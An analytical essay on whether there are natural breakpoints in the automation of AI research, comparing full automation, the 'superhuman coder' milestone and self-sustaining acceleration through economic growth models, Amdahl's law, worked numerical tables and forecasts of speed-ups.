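# Candidate natural breakpoints in the automation of AI research

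## What would make a breakpoint natural

AI research automation means that AI systems do work people used to do in developing new AI systems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes AI systems taking over a growing share of AI development from staff, a trend that could end with a system able to design its own successor. Many people who study the risks want to set a point before then at which a developer has to slow down or add safeguards. But because the share rises gradually, people can ask of any point why it should not come a little later.

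A natural breakpoint is a point on the path of automation where something changes in kind, so that drawing a line there is more than a convention. Water, for example, freezes at the same temperature whether we call it 0°C or 32°F, and no such change happens at 20°C (68°F).

### What AI research consists of

Suppose a researcher suspects that a model would learn faster if its training text contained fewer repeated passages. Someone has to write code that finds and removes the repeats, then train two small models, one on the cleaned text and one on the original. Someone also has to monitor the training runs, because runs fail. Someone then has to judge whether the difference is real and whether it would hold in a far larger model. If both seem true, the people who control the company's computing power decide whether to include the change in the next big training run, which can occupy a large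 cluster of chips for months.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides this work into four stages: generating and ranking ideas, designing experiments (including writing code and gathering data), running them, and analysing the results. Anthropic divides it only into engineering and research. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop, arranges the tasks in a ladder of roughly increasing difficulty: software and hardware engineering, conducting experiments, ideation, and finally strategy and leadership. Full automation requires AI to handle the tasks at the top of the ladder, but most existing tests of AI systems cover the lower ones.

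Automating part of AI research can mean very different things. An AI system might suggest hypotheses to a person who does everything else, or a team of AI systems might carry an idea from start to finish. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists over sixty research tasks and rates each from 0 to 5. At 2, the AI "assists" while a person drives the work. At 3, it "collaborates", doing large chunks under close direction. At 4, it "leads", completing most of the task from a general request while a person supervises. At 5, it works with little or no human involvement.

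Doing the work is also separate from having authority over it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes carrying out research from reviewing it and from deciding what to study or release. A company could hand over nearly all of its coding and still make every decision itself. A company may also let an AI system do less than it is able to do, so the share of tasks that AI *can* perform (the automated share, α) need not equal the share it *does* perform.

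### Thresholds, and the trouble with percentages

AI developers publish safety frameworks, policies that match safeguards to AI capabilities. A threshold is the level of capability or speed-up at which such a framework requires something new. In the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024, companies promised to set out the thresholds at which they would consider a severe risk intolerable unless adequately mitigated. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's definition, under which reaching a threshold signals both a meaningful rise in risk under the existing safeguards and a need to upgrade them. Setting the level in advance gives the company a target to prepare for and outsiders something to check. Developers' thresholds for AI research refer variously to the staff whose work AI could take over and to the pace of progress.

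Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) argue in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that companies have set their thresholds ad hoc and with little justification, and that a company with a weaker or vaguer trigger puts pressure on the others to match it. A natural breakpoint would help because rival companies could arrive at the same threshold without bargaining over it.

A framework could instead use a percentage, requiring new safeguards once AI does half of a company's research work. Pistillo and colleagues report Anthropic's estimate for August 2026, on Epoch AI's scale, that AI at least "collaborates" on more than 90% of its research and development work and "leads" on 26%. Anthropic was therefore either well past the 50% threshold or about halfway to it, depending on whether "does" means "at least collaborates on" or "leads".

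Even with that meaning fixed, the percentage depends on how the tasks are divided. If AI does eight of ten tasks, it does 80% of them. Splitting one of the other two, "choose the next experiment", into five smaller tasks that humans still do lowers the share to eight of fourteen, or 57%, though nothing in the laboratory has changed. Epoch AI sensibly splits a task where AI would plausibly take over the parts at very different times, but it acknowledges that other levels of detail would also work. Weighting the tasks by hours or by cost would give still other percentages.

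Even with an agreed count, the step from 49% to 51% looks much like the step from 39% to 41%. Toner and colleagues describe two ways in which automation adds to risk. People understand and control less of the research, and they have less time to respond to its results. Both effects grow with the degree of automation, with no obvious change in rate at a round number.

A conventional line can still be useful. Speed limits, for example, are conventional and save lives. But when the line is a percentage, there is no principled reason to reject a company's proposal to set it at 60 percent instead.

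### Elasticity and complements

Two terms from economics come up throughout the debate, and a restaurant kitchen is enough to explain both.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines an elasticity as the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay fixed. If a kitchen takes on 10% more cooks and serves 6% more meals, the elasticity of meals with respect to cooks is roughly 0.6.

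Cooks and stoves are complements, meaning each is worth more when there is plenty of the other. If a kitchen keeps adding cooks but not stoves, the extra cooks eventually have no stove to use, and the elasticity of meals with respect to cooks falls towards zero. Gas and electric stoves are substitutes, because a kitchen short of one can use the other. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. It is zero for inputs that work only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, and very large for inputs that are nearly interchangeable. When σ is below one, the inputs are complements, and the scarce one limits output however much there is of the other.

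A thousand AI programmers would achieve little without computing power for their experiments, or without anyone able to tell a good result from a fluke. Cunningham and colleagues name human labour, computing power and data as inputs whose shortage could hold back the rest. A bottleneck task is one that limits the pace of the whole because the other tasks cannot replace it.

### Three kinds of break

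People who talk about a turning point in AI research may have quite different shapes in mind for a graph over time.

A jump is a break in the level of research output. A laboratory produces several times as much one month as it did the month before, with no intermediate stage. In principle, removing a bottleneck all at once could cause a jump, as when a kitchen with twenty idle cooks gets ten stoves.

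A kink is a point where a curve stays continuous but starts to climb at a different rate. To look for one, Anterola and colleagues propose choosing a measure of AI progress, establishing its past trend, and checking whether a new model departs from it. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale, began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024. The speed-up roughly coincided with reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). A kink can therefore come from a new training method, without any feedback from AI into AI research.

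A change of regime is a break in the rule that governs the curve. Let A be the software level, a measure of how good AI algorithms are, usually the inverse of the computing power needed for a given result. Better algorithms make better AI systems, which help to find the next improvements, while the improvements themselves get harder to find. Hold the number of human researchers and the supply of computing power fixed, and ask which effect wins. The answer lies in one elasticity, which Cunningham and colleagues write as

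ℰ = d log(dA/dt) / d log A,

the percentage by which the flow of new improvements rises when the software level rises by one percent. Below one, the growth rate falls as A grows and progress slows. Above one, the growth rate rises, and progress keeps speeding up with no outside help, which is self-sustaining acceleration.

Some arithmetic shows how far apart the two sides are. Say that the first doubling of the software level takes 12 months. With an elasticity of 0.5, the next doubling takes 17 months and the one after it 24. At exactly one, every doubling takes 12. With an elasticity of 2, the second takes 6 months and the third takes 3. (This dividing line at one has nothing to do with the one that separates complements from substitutes, which belongs to σ.)

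A kink is easy to mistake for a change of regime because both can show up as faster progress. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) treats the change of regime as a stability boundary. Below the boundary, a small improvement fades over successive rounds of development, and above it the improvement multiplies, much as an infection dies out or spreads depending on how many people each patient infects. In this model, the boundary is not tied to a particular level of capability. A laboratory that uses a lot of money and chips can progress very fast below it, and one that has just crossed it can look ordinary for a while.

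### Four tests

The later sections apply the same four tests to each candidate. The tests are demanding, and a candidate might pass some and fail others.

The freezing pond suggests testing whether a breakpoint stays in the same place under different reasonable measures. The 2024 kink shifts somewhat between measures. The Epoch index puts it in April with a speed-up of 90%, while the METR time horizon, which tracks the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, puts it in October with a speed-up of 40%. Even within a single index, the size of the speed-up can depend on where the break is placed. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Anthropic's estimates, compares two possible dates for a later kink. The rate of progress rises by a factor of 1.86 if the break is at the release of the model Opus 4.5, and by a factor of 4.28 if it is at the next release, Opus 4.6.

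The choice of measure matters even more for a change of regime, because whether progress is speeding up can depend on the scale. Suppose the software level runs 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 in successive years. The yearly gains are 3, 5, 7 and 9, so progress is accelerating. In percentages the gains are 300, 125, 78 and 56, so progress is slowing down. Economists use percentages, as does the elasticity above, but that choice needs to be justified. The definition of A matters too. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that models which define A as computing efficiency describe an explosion of AI labour, meaning more copies of a system at work, and leave out any growth in how intelligent each copy is. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, concede that nobody yet knows how a measure of software quality should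 weigh the number of copies against the intelligence of each.

A point can also be stable without mattering, so another test is whether danger changes there or only output. Either can change without the other. Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capabilities, such as skill at improving algorithms, from broad ones that are useful across the economy, and the narrow ones might accelerate sharply with little effect outside the laboratory. Pistillo and colleagues regard the handover of decisions to AI systems as a step change in the risk of losing control, and they think that risk can materialise without an explosion in the pace of research. Someone who worries mainly about speed and someone who worries mainly about oversight may therefore want lines in different places.

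Another criterion is sharpness, meaning that the situation just below the point really differs from the situation just above it. A jump meets this criterion by definition, but a kink or a change of regime might not, because its effects take time to build up. If the first doubling again takes 12 months, the second takes 12.4 months with an elasticity of 0.95 and 11.6 months with an elasticity of 1.05. The boundary between the two cases is mathematically exact, but a company close to it would struggle to find that gap in real data. By the tenth doubling the gap is much larger, at 16.4 months against 8.8.

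Finally, a safety framework needs breakpoints that people can see coming early enough to have the safeguards ready. A point they can recognise only in hindsight cannot serve as a trigger. Full automation may not give enough warning, since Toner and colleagues note that evidence about the top rung of their ladder may appear only shortly before AI systems reach it.

The test of warning tends to conflict with the test of risk. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 and found them divided over red lines, meaning limits that should trigger a large response from developers or governments. One forecaster thought that the more concrete a red line becomes, the less closely it tracks the danger that prompted it. For example, a benchmark score is easy to monitor but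 may have little to do with an intelligence explosion, while "AI improves itself" is directly relevant but very hard to measure. Another researcher worried that a red line that comes too early would hamper useful work and one that comes too late would be useless.

### The three candidates

The automation of the last task that needs humans is the point at which people stop being a bottleneck anywhere in the research process.

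The superhuman coder, a milestone from the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, is an AI that does all the coding in AI research far faster and more cheaply than the best engineers.

Self-sustaining acceleration begins when AI progress keeps speeding up without growth in the number of human researchers or in computing power. The idea traces back to I. J. Good's 1965 argument about machines that design better machines.

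## Automating the last task that needs humans

The case for treating full automation as a natural breakpoint begins with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science that gives the speed-up of a whole job when only part of it gets faster.

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI takes over the tasks that used to fill 90 of them. If AI works ten times as fast as people did, those tasks now take 9 days. People still need 10 days for the rest, so the project takes 19 days instead of 100, a speed-up of about 5.3. In general, let p be the fraction of the original time that went into the automated tasks, and let s be the factor by which AI speeds them up. The new time, as a fraction of the old, is (1 − p) + p/s, and therefore

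speed-up = 1/((1 − p) + p/s).

| Share of the work automated (p) | AI 10 times as fast | AI 100 times as fast | AI 1,000 times as fast | AI instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | no limit |

Even if AI did its share instantly, the remaining human work would limit the speed-up to 1/(1 − p), where p is the share of the work AI does. That limit is 10 when AI does 90% of the work and 100 when it does 99%, and it disappears only at 100%. Automating the last task therefore matters a great deal if AI is almost infinitely fast at everything else. But if AI is ten times as fast as people, automating the last 1% raises the speed-up only from 9.2 to 10, which is too small a change to count as a breakpoint.

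### A cap that disappears only at the end

In Amdahl's law, the people who used to do the other 90 days of work simply go home. A real company would move them to the tasks that AI cannot yet do, and economists' models allow for this. A well-known one comes from Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. They treat the discovery of new ideas as a long list of tasks, of which people do some and machines do the rest. Research output R combines the work r(i) that goes into each task i:

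R = (∫ r(i)^((σ−1)/σ) di)^(σ/(σ−1)).

This formula is a kind of average, and σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, determines how much low values lower the result. At σ = 0.5 it becomes the harmonic mean, which Amdahl's law also uses to combine speeds. The harmonic mean of 1 and 1,000 is about 2, while their ordinary average is about 500. As σ approaches zero, only the smallest value counts. Aghion and colleagues describe production with σ below one as having "weak links". They connect it to the economist William Baumol's observation that industries with slow productivity growth come to take up a larger share of the economy.

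Now let AI labour be unlimited. The automated tasks get so much of it that they no longer hold anything back. The L human researchers spread themselves over the remaining share of tasks, 1 − α, so each of those tasks gets L/(1 − α). Putting this into the formula gives the most research that the company can produce:

cap = L(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ)).

With 1,000 researchers and σ = 0.5, the cap is 4,000 researcher-equivalents when AI can do half of the tasks, 100,000 at 90% and 10 million at 99%. Letting people move to the remaining tasks raises the limit at 90% to 100 times the original output, compared with 10 times under Amdahl's law. Still, the cap is finite at every share below 100% and disappears only at 100%.

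The effect on growth is even larger. Aghion and colleagues find that with σ below one, a one-off rise in the automated share raises the level of research but does not change its long-run growth rate, at least when ideas are getting harder to find. Once machines do every task, research no longer depends on a fixed number of people. More ideas raise economic output, more output pays for more machines, and more machines find more ideas. In the model, growth then accelerates so fast that output becomes infinite in finite time.

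Automating the last task that needs humans would be a change of regime. Unlike a figure such as 80%, this point doesn't depend on how finely one divides the tasks, because if people do none of them, they do none under any division.

Aghion and colleagues also show how much the result depends on σ. If σ is exactly one, growth can explode with only part of the work automated. In one of their examples, automating half of the tasks in research and half in ordinary production is enough, provided that new ideas raise output strongly. And even with σ below one, the cap need not hold research back for good. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year, a fixed staff concentrates on fewer and fewer tasks, the number of researchers per task grows exponentially, and the cap rises with it. It becomes a permanent obstacle only if automation stalls. (Tadepalli, whose model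 comes next, works out how fast automation would have to go for progress to keep accelerating.)

### When AI labour is limited

A cap that assumes unlimited AI labour says little about a laboratory with a limited number of chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses the same average over tasks but gives the company a finite amount of AI labour, X. People can do every task, AI can do a share α of them, and the company divides both kinds of labour so as to get the most research. The result is

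R = [α^(1/σ) X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − α)^(1/σ) L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)) when α is below α*,

R = L + X when α is at or above α*,

with α* = X/(L + X).

If a company has 1,000 researchers and AI labour equivalent to another 99,000, and σ is 0.5, the upper formula simplifies to 1/(α²/X + (1 − α)²/L) and α* is 99%.

| Automated share (α) | Cap with unlimited AI labour | Output with AI labour of 99,000 |
|---|---|---|
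| 0% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 50% | 4,000 | 3,960 |
| 90% | 100,000 | 55,000 |
| 95% | 400,000 | 86,100 |
| 98% | 2.5 million | 99,000 |
| 99% | 10 million | 100,000 |
| 100% | none | 100,000 |

At 50% automation, the human tasks are almost the only constraint on output, which is just under the cap they set. By 95%, the cap is far above output, and the constraint is the company's total supply of labour. The curve is steepest at about 93%, where one more percentage point of automation adds roughly 6,500 researcher-equivalents. Going from 98% to 99% adds only 1,000, and going from 99% to full automation adds none.

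At α*, every task gets the same amount of labour. The 99,000 units of AI labour cover 99% of the tasks and the 1,000 people cover the other 1%, so each percent of the tasks gets 1,000 units. If AI then learns one of the remaining tasks, the people who did it can move to other tasks, but none of those is short of labour. Just below α*, the remaining tasks are only slightly short of labour, so automating one of them helps only slightly. For any σ between zero and one, the slope of the output curve falls to exactly zero at α*, so the curve has no jump or kink there.

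The exception is σ = 0, where tasks need labour in fixed proportions. Output then rises at an increasing rate until automation reaches 99%, and stops rising there. This is a true kink, but it comes where the gains from automation end.

α* depends on the ratio of AI labour to people, so it changes whenever the company buys chips or makes its models cheaper to run. If AI labour rises to 999,000, α* moves to 99.9%, and automating the last 1% of tasks adds about 8% to output. If AI labour rises to 9,999,000, automating the last 1% nearly doubles output, from 5.05 million to 10 million. As AI labour grows without limit, α* approaches 100% and the original argument applies again. The disagreement about the last task is therefore largely about how much AI labour a company will have when it reaches that task.

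A snapshot of output also leaves out the gains that automating a task brings later. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate that in key sectors of the US economy, the productivity of machines at a given task has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of workers. They conclude that automation helps mainly by giving tasks to machines, which improve quickly. Automating a task above α* would add nothing immediately, but productivity at that task would then grow at the pace of machines, and the task would no longer hold up research once AI labour had grown. These estimates are preliminary and come from the wider economy, where machines have taken over tasks for centuries.

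Tadepalli warns against using the full model to study complete automation, because in that model the automated share approaches 100% but never reaches it. The formula for output at a given moment still holds at 100%, but it treats an AI that chose research directions better than any person as just a more efficient worker on that task, interchangeable with a larger number of mediocre ones. If more workers can't make up for lower quality on the last task to be automated, the formula understates the effect of AI mastering it.

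### What could make the last tasks matter more

The smooth curve depends on researchers moving freely between tasks. A specialist in making chips run faster may not be much good at deciding what the company should study next. In the extreme case, nobody moves, and people whose tasks AI takes over stop contributing. With the same 1,000 researchers and 99,000 units of AI labour, output at 90% automation is then about 9,200, instead of 55,000 with free movement. It is about 50,300 at 99% and 99,000 at 100%. Automating the last 1% therefore nearly doubles output, and the curve is steepest at the end. The curve is still continuous, so output would jump suddenly only if AI mastered that whole last 1% at once. Real companies fall between these extremes, since researchers can learn new work but need time to do so.

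Workers may also have a reason to keep doing tasks that AI could do. Philip Trammell, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The import of cross-task productivity* (2026), points out that programmers debug their own code faster than code they did not write. Suppose a programmer spends half the day writing code and half debugging it. If AI does the writing and debugging then takes twice as long, the programmer saves no time. Trammell expects that automating the second half of a job will have a much larger effect than automating the first half. *Workflows and Automation* models this effect by assuming that doing one task makes a worker better at related ones. In the model, automating the first few tasks in a closely linked cluster has little or no effect, because workers keep doing some of them for the practice. Automating the rest has a larger effect, because the practice no longer serves a purpose.

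That is a reason to expect gains to bunch up at the end of each cluster, but not necessarily at the end of research as a whole. A laboratory has many clusters, and if AI completes them in different months, the total gain can still rise fairly smoothly.

Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) reach a similar result in a different way in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*. In their model, AI can carry out several adjacent steps of a job as a chain, and a company may give AI a step that people do better because it falls in the middle of a chain. Two jobs with the same number of automatable steps can therefore gain very different amounts, depending on whether those steps are adjacent. A single human step in the middle of a workflow can add more time than the step itself takes, because it breaks the chain. In data on existing automation, they find that AI is more likely to carry out a step when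 it also does the neighbouring ones.

Another objection is that excellent work on most of a project can't make up for a failure in one part, such as a data bug that ruins a training run. The economist Michael Kremer built a theory of production on this idea in 1993 and named it after the O-ring, the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In an O-ring model, the qualities of the tasks multiply, so if any one is zero, the product is zero. Small error rates also compound. A project with 100 steps succeeds only 37% of the time if each step works 99% of the time, and about 90% of the time if each works 99.9% of the time.

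In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) apply the theory to a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among the tasks that machines have not taken over. Imas explains in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* that each automated task leaves the worker more time for the remaining ones, which raises their quality. Suppose a job has ten tasks, and a worker who spends a tenth of the day on each does them all at a quality of 1. If AI takes over nine of them at the same quality, the worker can spend the whole day on the tenth and do it at a quality of 10. An AI that then took over the last task at a quality of 1 would cut output by 90%. AI can therefore replace the worker without reducing output only if it does the last task as well as someone who spends the whole day on it.

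This raises the standard AI must meet on the last task, but output does not jump when AI meets it, because at that point AI is only as good as the person it replaces. The abrupt change is in the company's decisions. Gans and Goldfarb find that companies may automate several tasks together, even when the quality of the machines improves smoothly. Imas adds that a company has much more reason to pay for automating the last task in a job than one task of twenty, because only the last one saves a salary. A reader commenting on the article inferred that such jobs would become more and more valuable and then suddenly disappear. An AI company might therefore lay off its researchers quite suddenly while the pace of its research hardly changed.

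The last tasks to be automated may be the hardest. Anthropic says people still have an advantage in research taste, which means choosing which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach. Its researchers took 129 moments from real work sessions in which a person had gone off on an unproductive detour. They asked various models what to do next, and another model, which knew how the session had ended, judged the answers. The best model of November 2025 beat the person's choice 51% of the time, and the best model of April 2026 did so 64% of the time. This suggests that models are improving at the kind of judgement people expect to be automated last. It does not show that AI has better taste than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments where the person had chosen badly.

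Improvement can slow down, though. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy in which machines learn new tasks from data. In this model, even when all tasks are eventually automated, the share that people do shrinks only as a power law. For example, if the share falls in proportion to 1/t and is 10% after ten years, it will be 5% after twenty years and 1% after a hundred. If machines instead took over half of the remaining tasks each year, the share would fall from 10% to 1% in less than four years.

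New tasks may also appear as old ones disappear. Aghion and colleagues mention Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo's proposal that economies invent new tasks about as fast as they automate old ones, which would keep the automated share of tasks constant. In AI research, checking the work of AI systems is an obvious candidate for such a new task. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot review code as quickly as its model Claude writes it.

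The last tasks that need humans matter more the longer AI takes to learn them. In the meantime, the company keeps adding chips and making its models cheaper to run, so AI labour grows and α* rises towards 100%. By the time the last task is automated, the company may have thousands of AI researchers for every human one, and the tasks that still needed humans may well have been holding it back.

### A model of research on a fixed budget

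The economist Benjamin Jones, who co-wrote the chapter with Aghion, later modelled a single research team or company in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). The team has a fixed budget and buys human labour and machines at given prices. In the model, three quantities determine how much AI speeds up research: the share of tasks that machines can do, how productive they are at those tasks, and how strong the bottlenecks are.

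Jones's evidence for bottlenecks comes from earlier work with Mohammad Ahmadpoor on hundreds of scientific and technological fields. Tasks were complements in every field, and the estimate for the median field corresponds to σ = 0.5. That study compared teams made up of different people, and substitution between people and machines could differ. Jones also points out that a computer takes about a minute to invert a large regression matrix that would take a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not sped up by anything close to that factor. This comparison is informal, but I think it is hard to reconcile with tasks that substitute easily for one another.

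With σ at that level, and with machines already taking a third of research spending, infinitely good AI could speed up research by at most 4 times if it took over 25% of the tasks that people now do. The maximum is 225 times at 90%, and there is no maximum at 100%. But infinitely good AI is a strong assumption. If machines become ten times as productive as today's, and people start out doing half of all tasks, Jones's formula gives a speed-up of about 21 when AI has taken over 99% of the human tasks and 22.5 when it has taken over all of them. If machines become a thousand times as productive, the speed-up rises from about 1,300 to 2,250 over the same step. A fixed budget therefore leads to much the same conclusion as Tadepalli's fixed supply of labour, that the last task matters in proportion to how far ahead AI is on the others.

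Jones also asks what it would take to make research ten times as fast. However capable the AI is, it would have to take over at least about half of the tasks humans do. If it took over 60%, the machines would need to be roughly 100 times as productive as now, and at 80%, roughly 10 times. A tenfold acceleration thus requires "substantial but not complete automation", and a company could reach that speed with people still doing a fifth of their old tasks. Jones expects gains to vary widely between fields, with the largest where nearly all the work is thinking and smaller ones where much of it is experiments. AI research involves a lot of both thinking and experiments, and the experiments need computing power.

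### Defining full automation without a chosen number

If "full automation" means that people do literally nothing, a company where one researcher still approves the budget has not reached it. Any looser definition seems to need a numerical threshold. The blog Planned Obsolescence proposes counting AI research as fully automated if dismissing all technical staff at the leading AI company would slow its progress on relevant benchmarks by less than 25%. The author calls the figure "pretty arbitrary" and says a larger one would make the milestone less extreme and a smaller one would make it more extreme.

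The proposal avoids the problem of counting tasks, since nobody has to list them. It leaves other choices open, such as which benchmarks to use and how long to wait, since a company might keep going for a week on experiments its staff had already set up. The author thinks that current AI agents, left entirely alone, would probably get stuck, and research would stop within weeks.

In the worked example, the company produces 100,000 researcher-equivalents at both 99% and 100% automation, but the dismissal test gives very different results. At 99%, dismissing its 1,000 people reduces output to zero, because nobody does the remaining 1% of the tasks. At 100%, dismissing them reduces output by only 1%. Full automation can therefore be a sharp break in whether research needs people, even if it doesn't change how fast research goes. This matters for oversight because staff whom a company cannot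 do without can stop a project by refusing to work on it.

In practice the drop would be less sharp, since AI usually does a task badly before it does it well. Suppose AI can do the last 1% of tasks, but at a hundredth of a person's productivity. Dismissing everyone then slows research by about 17%, which meets the definition. At a thousandth of a person's productivity the loss is 42%, and at a ten-thousandth it is 75%. The loss reaches the 25% line at about 1/250 of a person's productivity, with no abrupt change at that point.

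Planned Obsolescence then defines three milestones that don't depend on a chosen percentage. AI reaches *adequacy* in a field when removing all the people would no longer stop output completely. Farming has not reached adequacy, because tractors and combine harvesters would stand idle without people, however much they add to the harvest. AI reaches *parity* when removing it would slow progress more than removing the people would. It reaches *supremacy* when removing the people would speed up progress. Chess has reached supremacy, because a person paired with a chess program can draw against another program only by deferring to their own program on every move.

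These definitions use a comparison instead of a number, but whether a company meets them still depends partly on how much AI labour it has. In the worked example, taking away the AI would cut output by 99% because there is so much of it. AI would reach parity while still several hundred thousand times less productive than people on the last 1% of tasks. A company with less AI labour would reach parity only with much better AI. Adequacy is less sensitive to the amount of AI labour, but it marks the point where unaided AI can barely make progress. The author doubts that anyone would notice this point, since no company would hand over its research to a system that had only just become able to do it.

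Supremacy has the clearest practical meaning of the three because it reverses a company's incentives. Keeping people in the research process makes the company faster until that point, after which every person who stays, including those who check the work, slows it down.

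## Superhuman coding and the milestones after it

AI has advanced further in coding than in most other parts of AI research, so a breakpoint in coding would come well before AI takes over the last research task done by humans. The best-known proposal is the superhuman coder in *AI 2027*. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published that scenario and several technical supplements in April 2025.

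### Thirty times as many, thirty times as fast

One of the supplements, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), defines the superhuman coder by how many AI agents a company could run and how fast they would work. With 5% of its computing budget, the company could run 30 times as many agents as it has human research engineers. On average, each agent would complete coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer, in any area where the company's researchers have expertise. Coding here means implementing experiments, and people may still choose which experiments to run. Speed refers to the time an agent takes to finish a task, so an agent that writes code very fast but has to redo most of it may not qualify.

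Lifland and Jurkovic want a cost and speed at which AI agents substantially outnumber human engineers, and they chose 30 as the threshold for "substantially". Research does not change abruptly at 30, because coding takes up almost no time whether the figure is 20, 30 or 50.

Limiting the agents to 5% of the company's chips leaves nearly all the rest for training and experiments. It also makes the milestone depend on the company's size and chip supply, not just the AI. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, estimate that the leading company of 2027 could use 5% of its chips to run the equivalent of 50,000 agents, each working 30 times as fast as the best humans. If the company has about 1,700 researchers, that meets the threshold of 30 agents per person. If it has 3,000, the same AI on the same chips falls short, and the company could reach the milestone by reducing its staff.

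By December 2025 the group had switched to a weaker milestone. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) uses the *automated coder*, an AI that can replace a project's entire coding staff. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes it as the point at which a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland explains both milestones as choices between AI and people who work without it. For the automated coder, those people are the company's current coding staff, while for the superhuman coder they are 30 copies of each staff member, all working 30 times as fast.

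The automated coder milestone resembles parity, as Planned Obsolescence defines it, but covers only coding. Its definition doesn't require choosing a numerical threshold, though whether a company has reached it depends, as with parity, on how much AI labour the company has. Lifland expects human engineers to remain useful after this milestone.

The next milestone is the superhuman AI researcher, which can do the whole job of the best human AI researcher, including the parts that need research taste. The same requirements of 30 times the numbers and 30 times the speed apply. Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder will also be a superhuman AI researcher, partly because people are bad at guessing which skills will be hard for AI.

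### Where the speed-ups come from

Kokotajlo and Lifland assign a speed-up to each milestone. A speed-up of 5 means that, with no significant growth in computing power, one week of research with AI improves the software as much as five weeks without AI.

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Speed-up | Time people alone would need to reach the next milestone | Projected date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | All coding in AI research | 5 | 4 years (or none, with a 15% chance) | March 2027 (assumed) |
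| Superhuman AI researcher | The whole job of the best AI researcher | 25 | 19 years | July 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best human | 250 | 95 years | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task, vastly better than the best human | 2,000 | | April 2028 |

These are median estimates, and they are very uncertain. For the step that would take people 95 years, the 80% interval runs from 2.4 years to 1 million years. The dates come from dividing the time people would need by a speed-up that rises along the way. For example, four years of human work takes about four months if the speed-up climbs steadily from 5 to 25.

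A speed-up of 2,000 means progress 2,000 times as fast as people would make on the same remaining problems. Because those problems get harder, progress would not be 2,000 times as fast as it is today. Kokotajlo and Lifland also note that the ratio eventually stops making sense, because some discoveries may be beyond people however long they work.

To estimate the first speed-up, they suppose that coding becomes about 100 times as fast and ask how a company could use that to get more from its chips. It could give one team all the chips for a while, because the next experiment would be ready soon after the last one ended (a factor of 1.5 to 3). It could also run smaller experiments (1.2 to 2), catch bugs early and stop failing runs (1.2 to 2), and test more variables at once (1.1 to 1.5). Copies of one AI share the same blind spots, which could reduce the gain (0.8 to 1). Together these guesses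 give 5.8, with a 90% interval from 3.4 to 10. They settle on 5 and say that "this is just a guess".

This method probably overestimates the speedup. When Kokotajlo and Lifland applied it to the superhuman AI researcher, they got 417 and rejected the result as too high. They also cite a survey that asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies to imagine 30 copies of every colleague, each working 30 times as fast. When asked directly, the employees estimated that progress would be about 5 times as fast, but multiplying their estimates for the separate benefits gave about 14. If the 5.8 is too high by the same proportion, a superhuman coder would make software progress only about twice as fast.

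For the superhuman AI researcher, the authors rely on surveys instead. From informal polls about working with less computing power, they infer that a staff working 30 times as fast on the same chips would make progress about 7 times as fast. They multiply this by 3 for having 30 times as many workers and by 2.5 for making everyone as good as the best researcher, then discount for lost diversity to get 26. The survey of five employees gives 24 after adjustments, and the authors settle on 25.

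The two largest speed-ups rest on a survey of eight of the authors' friends, all current or former employees of OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The respondents estimated how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as the best person there instead of the median one. Counting only research taste, the median answer was 3.25. The superintelligent AI researcher is defined as better than the best human by twice the gap between the best and the median. Since 3.25 squared is about 10, the speed-up rises from 25 to 250, and a further factor of 8 gives 2,000. Even if the eight answers are right about people, the calculation assumes that extra skill keeps speeding up research at much the same rate far above the human range.

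### The bet against Amdahl's law

If coding takes half of research time and becomes 30 times as fast, research becomes only 1.9 times as fast. For a fivefold speed-up, coding would have to take about 83% of research time. Even if coding became 100 times as fast, it would still have to take about 81%.

Kokotajlo and Lifland accept that bottlenecks matter but deny that the speed of today's tasks limits the speed of research as a whole. They imagine an AI that is brilliant at choosing experiments but worse than people at implementing them. Even if implementation took up half of the research time and never got faster, research could more than double in speed, because the company would learn more from each experiment.

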